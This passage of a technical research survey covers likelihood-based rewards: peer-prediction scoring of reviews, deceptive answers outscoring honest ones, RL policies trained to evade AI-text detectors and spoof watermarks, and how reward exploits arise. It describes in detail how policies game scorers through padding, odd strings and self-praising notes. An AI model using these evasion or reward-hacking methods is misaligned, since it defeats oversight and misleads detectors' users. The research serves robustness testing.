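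Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005 for simple reports such as "good" or "bad". Suppose one reviewer's "good" implies a 70% chance that the next reviewer also answers "good". If that happens, the first reviewer's score is the logarithm of 0.7. The true probabilities maximize the average score, so honesty is a reviewer's best strategy as long as the other reviewer is honest too. This method requires knowing how one reviewer's report predicts another's, which is infeasible for free text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the probabilities. A frozen scorer reads one review and computes the log-likelihood of the other.

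### Pointwise mutual information

Let $y$ be the review being scored and $a$ the other reviewer's text. The information gain from $y$ about $a$ is also called their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y;a)=\log p_S(a\mid y)-\log p_S(a)$$

If the scorer's probabilities are right, the average PMI over many pairs estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers' texts, a standard measure of how much one text reveals about the other.

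Two reviews of the same paper predict each other partly because both mention its topic, which anyone could take from the abstract. The remedy is to show the scorer a synopsis $z$, such as the abstract, in both terms:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y;a\mid z)=\log p_S(a\mid y,z)-\log p_S(a\mid z)$$

Invented numbers show the effect:

| Review being scored | Log-likelihood of the other review | PMI | Log-likelihood, with abstract | PMI given the abstract |
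|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −60 | – | −53 | – |
| Restates the abstract | −53 | 7 | −53 | 0 |
| Restates it and adds a minor criticism | −50 | 10 | −50 | 3 |
| Makes a serious criticism only | −51 | 9 | −44 | 9 |

Without the abstract, the second review beats the serious criticism by 10 to 9. With the abstract in the scorer's context, restating it adds nothing to the score, and the serious criticism wins by 9 to 3. The order changes because the scorer processes the candidate with the abstract in context, not because of the subtraction.

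### GEM

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a method for grading reviews called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). The main tests use a frozen Llama-3.1-8B as the scorer. A variant, GEM-S, also conditions on a synopsis.

Before scoring, GPT-4o rewrites both reviews as lists of short judgments, each with an opening such as "The reviewer criticizes". This removes differences in style that could help or hurt the prediction. GPT-4o is also instructed to leave out the paper's topic, methods and findings. A drawback is that a precise objection to one experiment and a vague complaint about the experiments can end up as nearly the same line.

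Xu and colleagues compared the scores with an instructor's grades of A, B or C for about 180 student reviews of project proposals from a machine learning course. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. A GPT-4o judge that read each proposal and review and gave a score out of 10 did slightly better on this ordinary text, at 0.54.

### Degraded, rephrased and padded reviews

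The case for GEM rests on what happened when Xu and colleagues altered reviews. They took 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, with three human reviews of each. They edited one review and used the other two as targets. Three of the edits removed information:

- They deleted every other sentence.
- They deleted the same sentences and had GPT-4o fill the gaps with uninformative ones.
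- They replaced the review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone.

The other edits were meant to leave the information unchanged. Some had GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 rephrase the review. Others padded it with a one-sentence summary of its main points and a fixed introduction to each section that explained at length what the section would discuss.

The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

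| Edit | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences replaced with filler | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Padded | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was more sensitive to missing sentences than GEM was, but it scored a review by a model that had never seen the paper higher than the human original. Rephrasing and padding also raised the judge's scores. GEM and GEM-S lowered the score in every row. The benefit of conditioning is clearest for the abstract-only review, whose penalty tripled when the scorer was also given the abstract.

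In theory, padding or rephrasing a review without looking at the paper again can't increase its mutual information with someone else's review. This follows from the data processing inequality, which holds for the true probabilities, but GEM uses a language model's estimates of them.

Much of the observed resistance came from the rewriting step. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.2-90B for that step, padding raised the GEM score by 0.14, more than it had raised the judge's score. Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 raised the GEM score by 0.12. The scorer was the same in both experiments, so the difference came from how much of the padding and style survived the rewriting. Xu and colleagues expect better models to rewrite more reliably. But a policy trained on GEM would be rewarded for any text that the rewriting model handles badly.

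### Where conditioning on a synopsis fails

According to Lu and colleagues, conditioning should work when the information that takes little effort to produce follows entirely from the synopsis and the scorer's predictions are close to the true probabilities. A lazy review then scores about as well as no review, and a careful one keeps its advantage over the lazy one.

The first condition fails if a reviewer can easily get information from another source. Xu and colleagues found this problem when they had about 20 language models review the ICLR papers. Several of the larger models outscored the human reviewers, even with GEM-S conditioned on the abstract. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models were collecting strengths and limitations that authors had stated in their papers, which human reviewers often don't repeat. When they added a summary of these statements to the synopsis, the human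 reviewers came first. With a 70-billion-parameter scorer, Claude 3 Opus, the best of the models, fell from 25.8 without a synopsis to 11.5 with the abstract and 5.9 with the longer synopsis.

So the designer has to know in advance which information a reviewer can get with little effort. Lu and colleagues found that using the abstract as the synopsis was enough for ICLR 2020 reviews, where human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's scored higher than GPT-3.5's. A longer synopsis isn't always better. A limitation that the authors acknowledge may still be the best reason to reject a paper, but a reviewer who stresses it gets little credit if the synopsis includes it.

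The second condition depends on the scorer. With the 8-billion-parameter scorer, Claude 3 Opus still scored 20.2 after conditioning on the longer synopsis, compared with 5.9 with the larger scorer. One possible reason is that a weaker scorer uses the synopsis poorly, so a review that repeats its main points still helps. Another is that the first review shows the scorer what the list of judgments should look like. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but a policy would be rewarded for either effect.

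Conditioning also can't help if the other reviewers supply only information that takes little effort to produce. Xu and colleagues warn that if everyone submitted reviews written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o might get the highest score.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) keeps the idea of shared information but does not use likelihoods. GPT-4o-mini is shown two responses and asked whether both come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs it recognizes, plus the share of different-source pairs it recognizes, minus one. If it recognizes 80% of the same-source pairs and 90% of the different-source pairs, the score is 0.7.

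Their argument for a bounded score is statistical. Without assumptions about the distribution of texts, $N$ pairs can't reliably certify more than about $\log(2kN^2)$ units of ordinary mutual information, where $1/k$ is part of the allowed chance of error. With 300 pairs and $k=20$, the limit is about 15, and each further unit takes 1.65 times as many pairs. For the bounded score, the limit is $1-1/(2kN^2)$, which is very close to its maximum. GEM's averages can exceed 15 on 300 papers only because GEM assumes the scorer's probabilities are accurate.

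Robertson and Koyejo compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, some faithful and others deliberately misleading or careless. They then altered the text mechanically. The table shows the chance that a pair of faithful summaries scores higher than a pair with one bad summary, so random guessing would give 0.5. The likelihood column uses the PMI score under Llama-3.3-70B. The judge could see the original post.

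| Alteration | Likelihood | Same-source question | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Every fifth character's case flipped | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Tags inserted | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Row of X's added | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Short codes inserted at intervals | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The row of X's also raised the likelihood scores by 0.20 on average, which fits how the score is computed. If both summaries end in the same odd string, the scorer assigns the string a low probability when given the second summary alone, but a high probability when given the first summary as well. The string seems to carry information because the scorer's input doesn't include the fact that every summary has it. Robertson and Koyejo don't describe a rewriting step like GEM's, which would probably have removed the X's.

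The same-source question also has weaknesses. On ICLR reviews it reached only 0.54, and the likelihood score reached 0.48. When a review subtly misstated a paper's results, the two texts still plainly concerned the same paper, and the average same-source score was 0.893, against 0.901 for faithful reviews.

### Deceptive answers and the size of the scorer

Peer prediction can also score answers to ordinary questions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) has several models answer the same question, then scores each answer by how much it helps a frozen scorer predict the others. The scorer first sees three earlier questions with answers from the same pair of models, so it can learn how their answers relate.

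The scoring method was meant to let weak models supervise strong ones, and small scorers did work better than large ones. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, with an AI judge of the same size for comparison.

| Parameters | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

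Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong scorer can work out the answer by itself, so another model's answer gives it little new information. That would account for a correlation near zero but not a negative one. Averaged by subject, scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80) and not at all in the humanities (0.02).

The theory assumes that the other participants are honest, and the scoring can fail when they are not. With four answers and Mistral-7B as the scorer, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the four models had instructions to deceive, because lies that resemble each other predict each other well. A smaller scorer, SmolLM-360M, still gave honest answers higher scores when two of the four were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

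### Training on peer prediction scores

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model on these scores. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered a large set of questions, and SmolLM-135M scored the answers. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, which gave about 120,000 pairs. They then trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer in a pair more probable and the lower-scoring one less probable.

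Training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by a 7-billion-parameter judge. This is a good result for a scorer about a sixtieth the size of the policy. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method withstands optimization pressure, but the result is weaker evidence about exploits, because the pairs were fixed before training and the policy never had new text scored. The task may also have been unusually easy. One of the four sources of answers was deceptive, so many of the low-scoring answers were probably deceptive too, and the policy may mainly have unlearned a habit it had just acquired. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model.

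None of these studies trained a policy to search for high-scoring text, and a score that resists a fixed list of manipulations might not resist such a search. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test responses optimized for overlap, such as ones that include as many source details as possible, whether or not they are useful.

GEM's design suggests that a policy could list every complaint reviewers commonly make, a strategy similar to writing generic story plans. An additional criticism lowers the score only if it makes the other review harder to predict. The rewriting step would leave requests for more baselines or clearer writing intact, since they contain no details to remove. Subtracting the gain for a review of some other paper, as Gurung and colleagues did with chapters, should remove part of the credit for such criticisms, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

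## Training against AI-text detectors and watermark tests

Some AI-text detectors treat very predictable text as a sign that a language model wrote it, so a policy trained to look human can raise its reward by writing less predictable text. The rewards in the previous sections instead favored text that a scorer can predict well, or text that helps it predict something else. Researchers have trained policies against detectors mostly to test whether the detectors are reliable enough for schools and publishers.

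### How likelihood-based detectors work

A language model writes by sampling from its own predictions, so its text tends to be probable under that model and similar ones. People choose improbable words more often. Using GPT-2 as the scorer, David and Gervais (2025) found in *AuthorMist* that news summaries written by people had median perplexities of roughly 50 to 75, compared with roughly 25 to 40 for AI paraphrases of the same summaries.

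The simplest likelihood-based detector computes a text's log-likelihood under a scoring model and classifies the text as machine-written if the value is above a threshold. Another uses the rank of each token among the scoring model's predictions. DetectGPT compares the text's likelihood with that of slightly reworded copies. According to *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), rewording usually makes machine text much less probable but hardly changes the likelihood of human text.

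Raw likelihood also depends on the subject. The detector doesn't see the prompt, so an AI-written story on a strange topic can look surprising, and a person's routine business letter can look predictable. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by measuring how far the log-likelihood is from its expected value:

$$d(y)=\frac{\sum_t\log p_S(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\mu(y)}{\sigma(y)}$$

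$\mu(y)$ is the average total if each token were a fresh draw from the scorer's predictions at that position, and $\sigma(y)$ is the standard deviation of that total. A high value means the actual tokens were more probable than typical draws, which suggests a machine wrote the text.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published the same year, divides instead of subtracting, and uses two similar language models:

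$$B(y)=\frac{\sum_t\log p_1(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t\sum_v p_1(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log p_2(v\mid y_{<t})}$$

The numerator measures how surprising the text is to one model. The denominator measures how surprising that model's predictions are to the other model at the same positions. A low ratio suggests a machine. Invented figures show what both corrections do, assuming for simplicity that the denominator equals the expected value:

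| Text | Mean log-likelihood | Expected value | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business letter by a person | −2.3 | −2.2 | −0.1 | 1.05 |
| AI story on a strange topic | −2.6 | −3.0 | +0.4 | 0.87 |

Judged by raw likelihood, the letter looks more machine-like than the story. Both corrections reverse the order.

Some detectors compare a text's log-probability with the value expected if its tokens were drawn from the scorer's own predictions. To look human to these detectors, a policy has to choose tokens that are less probable than an average draw at that point. Moving to a stranger topic makes a text less probable, but it lowers the expected value too. Repetition raises a reward that favors predictable text, but it is counterproductive here because once the scorer predicts a copy, each copied token is more probable than an average draw.

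Fast-DetectGPT's score also depends on length. If the difference per token is constant, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With a difference of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 2 per token, the score is 2 for 100 tokens and 4 for 400. A policy could therefore make its text look more human to the detector by writing less.

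Many detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing, rather than tests based on likelihood. They often start from RoBERTa, a language model designed to encode text rather than generate it. A classifier outputs the probability that a text is machine-written, not the probability of the text itself. Any difference between the two sets of examples can influence this output, including vocabulary, punctuation and length. A policy trained against a classifier has no particular reason to become less predictable, so these cases are a useful comparison with likelihood-based detectors.

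### Rewarding improbable text

An early study, *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues, 2023), found both kinds of detector vulnerable. It used reinforcement learning to tune only a few input vectors placed before the prompt, leaving the language models frozen. The detectors' F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, fell by about 42% for a classifier and about 22% for DetectGPT. The study suggests that DetectGPT's score fell less because DetectGPT was less accurate to begin with, and so provided a weaker training signal.

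Nicks and colleagues provide the clearest example of a reversed likelihood reward. Their policy, Llama-2-7B, wrote two continuations of each web page opening. A detector selected the one it scored as more human, and direct preference optimization made that one more probable. The likelihood-based detectors computed likelihoods with a frozen copy of the starting model. This gave them an advantage they may lack in practice, when the model that wrote a text is unknown.

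The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector used for testing | Before training | Trained against log-likelihood | Trained against DetectGPT | Trained against RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
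| Token rank | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

After training against the log-likelihood detector, the policy's text was less probable than human text in about two thirds of comparisons, so training had lowered its likelihood too far to match human text. DetectGPT still worked fairly well on this text, presumably because comparing a passage with reworded copies of itself cancels part of a general drop in likelihood. The classifier didn't get worse, so it was probably relying on something other than predictability.

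The overshoot is what the reward calls for, since it has no point at which text is surprising enough. Suppose the scorer is also the reference model for the KL penalty, and the reward is the mean log-likelihood with its sign reversed. For outputs of one fixed length, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/(\beta|y|)}$$

The KL penalty mostly reinforces a reward that favors probable text, but it opposes the reward here, so its strength matters a great deal. For a 200-token text, the exponent is 0.5 at $\beta=0.01$, which makes the policy's writing more varied. At $\beta=0.005$ the exponent is zero and every string of tokens is equally likely. With an even weaker penalty the exponent is negative, and the policy favors the strings that are least probable under the reference model.

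Nicks and colleagues trained on pairs of texts labeled only by which looked more human, so the formula doesn't describe their runs exactly. But a weak penalty still had the expected effect. They trained three policies against GPTZero, a commercial detector that combines several signals, each with a different penalty. The policy with the weakest penalty gave the lowest detector AUC, 0.06, but wrote nonsense, including a continuation of a neuroscience abstract that turned to British army battalions in Singapore.

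The text stayed readable under stronger penalties. Human annotators compared 182 pairs of passages from the starting model and a policy trained against Originality, another commercial detector, and preferred the starting model's text 61% of the time. GPT-4 compared the starting model's text with that of policies trained against the RoBERTa classifier. It slightly preferred the policies' text under the two stronger penalties, but chose it only 41% of the time under the weakest. The annotators and GPT-4 judged different policies, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest caution about relying on an AI judge alone.

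### Text that became too surprising

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to paraphrase AI-written text. Their reward combined a RoBERTa classifier with Fast-DetectGPT, which used a frozen 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model as its scorer, plus a small term for preserving meaning. They held two other detectors out of training, Binoculars and the MAGE classifier. In the table, each detector's threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

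| Detector | Used in training | AI texts flagged before (%) | Flagged after (%) | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | yes | 20.3 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 38.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Binoculars | no | 36.7 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| MAGE classifier | no | 84.3 | 8.9 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

An AUC of 0.06 is far from chance, although Ranganath and Ramesh describe the two likelihood-based detectors as close to random chance after the attack. At that AUC, the detector rated the rewritten text as more human than real human text in 94% of comparisons. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that such a detector still separates the two kinds of text, but with the labels swapped. If its rule were reversed, Binoculars would tell the rewritten text from human text better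 than it had recognized the original AI text. The policy learned to push its text past the detector's threshold, not to match the predictability of human writing, so a detector that also flagged unusually surprising text might catch much of its output.

Ordinary paraphrasing by an AI model changed the text much less:

| Measure | Original AI text | Ordinary AI paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
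| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 148.7 |
| Similarity of meaning, as in the reward (0–1) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Each text implies the other (0–1) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Writing quality, AI judge (1–5) | – | 3.78 | 2.51 |
| Similarity of meaning, AI judge (1–5) | – | 4.06 | 2.64 |

The perplexity is more than twice the typical values that David and Gervais found for human summaries, although the texts differ. The measure of meaning used in the reward fell only to 0.90, while the score on a stricter test fell by two thirds. In that test, a separate model estimates whether the original implies the paraphrase and vice versa, and the lower estimate is the score, so leaving things out lowers it.

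The StealthRL policy sometimes left out much of the original text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the original was a five-sentence news passage about an Olympic rower whom a celebrity had mistakenly congratulated on winning gold. The policy kept only the first sentence, slightly reworded. The examples that Ranganath and Ramesh chose to print are complete and read well, so it's not clear how common such omissions are.

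Ranganath and Ramesh got much better results in a smaller test that they used to choose the reward's weights. In that test, the version they selected had a perplexity of 31.7 and a writing quality of 4.10, and three detectors flagged an average of 5.0% of its texts. They caution against comparing this test directly with the main one, but they don't explain the large gap in quality.

### Policies trained against classifiers

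David and Gervais trained six versions of a 3-billion-parameter paraphrasing policy, each against a different detector. Two of the detectors were open classifiers and four were commercial services, which may combine a classifier with likelihood measures. After training, the detector used to train each version classified between 92% and 100% of its rewritten texts as human, although the paper's abstract gives a lower range. A selection step in the test raised these rates by keeping whichever of several rewrites the detectors scored as most human.

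One of these successes, against OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, made the text easier to detect. The classifier had already labeled every unmodified AI text in the test as human, so training against it could not raise that rate, which fell to 95.7%. By AUC, detectability rose from 0.62 for the original text to 0.77 after training.

David and Gervais found that AuthorMist raised perplexity from the AI range toward the human one, with some texts reaching 300 to 400, and they consider this a key reason why the method works. Later tests by other researchers had mixed results. Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 26.3 for AuthorMist's rewrites, higher than the original text's 20.3. Ranganath and Ramesh measured 18.9, lower than the original's 26.7. Both groups took their texts from the same benchmark but used different scorers to measure perplexity.

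Binoculars flagged only 3.6% of the rewrites with lower perplexity, compared with 36.7% of the originals. It scores perplexity relative to a baseline computed from its models, so a text can apparently become more predictable overall and still be less likely to be flagged.

The June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues supports this. They trained their policy against the MAGE classifier alone and made preserving meaning a requirement rather than a reward term with a fixed weight. The average similarity to the original had to stay above 0.85 on BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. The weight on meaning increased whenever the average fell below this floor and decreased once the average recovered.

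At its standard threshold, MAGE flagged 99% of the original AI texts and 27% of the rewritten ones. Without the floor, MAGE flagged about 10% of the rewrites, but average similarity fell to 0.80. With the floor, the rewrites had a perplexity of 20.6 under the policy's starting model, close to the originals' 20.3. An AI judge scored the rewrites 4.94 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 2.94 for StealthRL.

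Sample texts from these policies contain small oddities of style, such as the extra commas and interruptions in "did not, in fact, win a medal". The policy trained without any reward for meaning also made grammatical errors. Another policy, trained with equal weight on evasion and similarity, ended its rewrite with a note calling the text accurate and natural-sounding, and the classifier gave that text a perfect score for looking human. It's unclear from one example whether the note helped, but it resembles the solved problem that an Intuitor policy added to its answers.

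BERTScore is a better safeguard than whole-sentence similarity. When Wang and colleagues swapped who did what to whom in a set of test sentences, sentence similarity fell by an average of 0.5% and BERTScore by 6.1%. But the BERTScore floor of 0.85 would still miss some of these errors. "Marcus gave Alicia the camera" scored 0.92 against a sentence in which Alicia gave it to Marcus. The floor also applies to the average score, so accurate rewrites can make up for a few bad ones.

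### SHADE and simpler language

Likelihood-based detectors discourage repetition, but it returned when the reward was a classifier's score. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes SHADE, a method entered in a competition to write text that unseen detectors would accept as human. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a classifier modeled on a strong detector from the previous year. The reward did not measure meaning or quality.

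The best policy passed as human on 65 of 66 test prompts, compared with 1 of 66 before training. This test allowed several attempts at each prompt and used the classifier to select which text to keep. With a single attempt, the policy passed on 39 prompts (59.1%).

| Measure | Before training | SHADE |
|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 551 | 374 |
| Sentences per text | 22.4 | 13.8 |
| Different words divided by total words | 0.478 | 0.414 |
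| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Repeated two-word sequences (%) | 13.8 | 22.3 |
| Repeated three-word sequences (%) | 4.3 | 10.6 |

Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the policy succeeded mainly by writing shorter, simpler text with a smaller vocabulary. The drop in variety is larger than it looks, because shorter texts normally have a higher proportion of different words. But the sentences didn't get shorter. Dividing the average word count by the average sentence count gives about 25 words per sentence before training and 27 after, so the gain in reading ease must come from shorter words.

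Simplicity alone probably doesn't explain the result. Another version wrote even more readable text, with a score of 58.3, but passed on only 80.3% of prompts. A version with a stronger KL penalty repeated itself more and also passed on 80.3%, so repetition doesn't explain it either. Training the whole model without a KL penalty produced strings of repeated tokens. Tommasel and Rodriguez don't report perplexity, but such strings are usually very predictable. A policy can apparently pass a classifier with text that a likelihood-based detector should flag.

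### Transfer to detectors outside training

Wang and colleagues tested several methods on the same texts with five detectors, which allows the most direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of texts each detector flagged at its normal threshold. Wang and colleagues trained their policy against MAGE, while StealthRL's reward came from RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT.

| Detector | Original AI text | Ordinary AI paraphrase | Wang and colleagues | StealthRL |
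|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (classifier) | 99 | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| RoBERTa (classifier) | 68 | 53 | 42 | 46 |
| RADAR (classifier) | 72 | 74 | 64 | 99 |
| Binoculars (likelihood) | 53 | 26 | 8 | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (likelihood) | 47 | 26 | 9 | 0 |

StealthRL's success against Fast-DetectGPT carried over completely to Binoculars, even though the two detectors use different models and formulas. Both compare a text's likelihood with the likelihood expected under a language model, so text surprising enough to evade one should usually evade the other. Nicks and colleagues saw the same pattern between detectors based on log-likelihood and token rank.

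The classifiers were harder to fool this way. RADAR flagged almost every StealthRL text and 72% of the originals. Its developers had trained it on paraphrases meant to evade detection, which may explain this result. MAGE also flagged nearly all the StealthRL texts at its normal threshold, but missed most of them at the stricter threshold that Ranganath and Ramesh used. This fits its AUC of 0.89 in their test, since the training had lowered the scores without changing the ranking much.

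The policy trained against the MAGE classifier evaded the likelihood-based detectors better than it evaded the other classifiers. More than half of that effect came from paraphrasing itself and the rest from training, since an ordinary paraphrase already cut the share of text flagged by Binoculars from 53% to 26%. The trained policy's text had a perplexity of 20.6, which was higher than the 16.3 of an ordinary paraphrase but about the same as that of the original text.

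Policies tend to be best at evading the detector they were trained against. When Wang and colleagues trained a second policy against RADAR on another collection of texts, RADAR flagged 5% of its rewrites, while MAGE still flagged 81%. In the competition, SHADE's two entries finished sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking, despite its near-perfect result against the classifier used in training.

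Some detectors are much better training targets than others. Averaged over all six detectors, 95% of the texts from the AuthorMist version trained against Originality passed as human, compared with 32% for the version trained against OpenAI's classifier. Nicks and colleagues suggest that training against detectors that are hard to fool produces policies that transfer better, because those detectors' scores reflect features that other accurate detectors also use. Their results mostly fit this explanation. The policy trained against simple log-likelihood lowered its target's AUC to 0.32 but transferred poorly, while the policies trained against Originality and token rank left their targets' AUC at about 0.6 and transferred better. The policy trained against DetectGPT is an exception, since it both fooled its target and transferred well.

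### How a watermark test works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's developer deliberately adds to its text. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design, in which a rule divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens and the generator shifts probability from the red tokens to the green ones. The division usually depends on a secret key and the preceding tokens, so it changes throughout the text and readers don't notice the watermark.

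A detector with the key counts the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ of them by chance. The z-score expresses how far the actual count $g$ is above this, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 80 green ones. The expected number by chance is 50, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{200\times0.25\times0.75}$, or about 6.12, so the z-score is 30/6.12, or about 4.9. If each token of an unmarked text independently had a one-in-four chance of being green, about two in a million such texts would contain 80 or more green tokens.

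The usual watermark test counts green tokens, so its score is not a likelihood. Each green token counts as one, whether a language model would have given it a probability of 0.9 or 0.001, and the test doesn't need a language model. Probabilities matter only when the text is written. Where the next token is almost certain, raising the probability of green tokens rarely changes the choice, so very predictable passages carry a weaker watermark. A different test could compare a text's likelihood under the watermarked and unwatermarked versions of a model, and a reward from that test would be one of the likelihood-based rewards this report covers.

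Length affects the z-score in the same way as it affects Fast-DetectGPT's score. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the length, and the standard deviation only with its square root:

| Tokens | Green tokens | Share | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 4.9 |
| 800 | 320 | 40% | 9.8 |

A reward for a low z-score therefore favors short text, and a reward for a high one favors long text, even if the share of green tokens stays the same. Repetition could also raise the score. When a passage repeats exactly, its tokens mostly keep the same colors, so four copies of the 50-token text would score about 4.9 without adding real evidence. A test can avoid this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

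Detectors normally work better on longer samples, but training a model against a detector can remove most of that benefit. Nicks and colleagues found that doubling the sample length raised the RoBERTa classifier's AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 for text from the starting model. For text from the model trained against the classifier, the same doubling raised the AUC only from 0.63 to 0.67.

### Training against watermarks

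*MarkSec* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of attack on watermarks. Stealing recovers information about the secret pattern, scrubbing weakens the watermark in existing text, and spoofing makes unmarked text look marked. Spoofing could make a company appear responsible for text that its model never wrote. Training for spoofing teaches the policy to raise the detection score, whereas training against a detector usually teaches it to lower the score.

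*RLSpoofer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to spoof watermarks without access to the detectors or to the watermarks' internal rules. It reports strong results with five policies and six watermarking methods. Some of these methods change token probabilities and others change only how the generator samples from them, so the weakness isn't limited to the green-and-red design. These results are hard to compare with those of other attacks because, according to *MarkSec*, researchers have mostly studied each type of attack separately, with different detector thresholds and measures of success.

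Developers can also use reinforcement learning for defense. An and colleagues used it to design the green and red lists, rewarding detectability, text quality, and resistance to removal and spoofing. Training was unstable because these goals partly conflict. The enormous number of possible lists also created many ways to exploit the rewards. The researchers anchored the reward terms to stabilize training and added further terms to prevent exploits.

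## Which normalizations change what the policy is rewarded for

Most of the methods described so far adjust a likelihood before using it as a reward, by subtracting something from it, dividing it by something or limiting its range. Some of these adjustments change which outputs training reinforces. Others seem just as sensible but don't, because training compares only outputs for the same prompt. Ranking several outputs for one prompt before and after an adjustment shows which kind it is, since only the first kind changes their order.

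### Baselines that cancel

Let $b$ be any number that depends on the prompt and the target text but not on what the policy wrote. If training subtracts $b$ from every reward in a group of $G$ outputs, the group-relative advantage is

$$A_i=(R_i-b)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-b)=R_i-\bar R$$

The baseline lowers each reward and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. It doesn't change the standard deviation, so it still has no effect after dividing by the standard deviation.

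Information gain subtracts the target's log-likelihood before the scorer has read any output, which is the same number for every output. Suppose this number is −11, and the log-likelihoods after four different outputs are −12, −10, −9 and −9. The information gains are then −1, 1, 2 and 2, and subtracting their average of 1 gives advantages of −2, 0, 1 and 1. The raw log-likelihoods average −10 and give the same advantages. Information gain alone therefore favors the same outputs as raw likelihood, and generic advice that exploits one also exploits the other.

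Liu and colleagues proved this when they developed NOVER, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves it for right-or-wrong rewards. A lemma by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, which also covers other training algorithms, states that subtracting any expression that doesn't depend on the chain of thought leaves the expected update unchanged.

There is an exception when the policy's current weights compute the baseline. The lemma subtracts the baseline only from the number that weights each output. If a trainer instead differentiates the whole information gain, the supervised term becomes

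$$\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,y)-\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)$$

The second part trains the policy to give the right answer a lower probability when it doesn't reason first, which raises the information gain without improving the reasoning. This follows from the product rule, and the papers don't discuss it. Treating the baseline as a fixed number or computing it with a separate copy of the policy avoids the problem.

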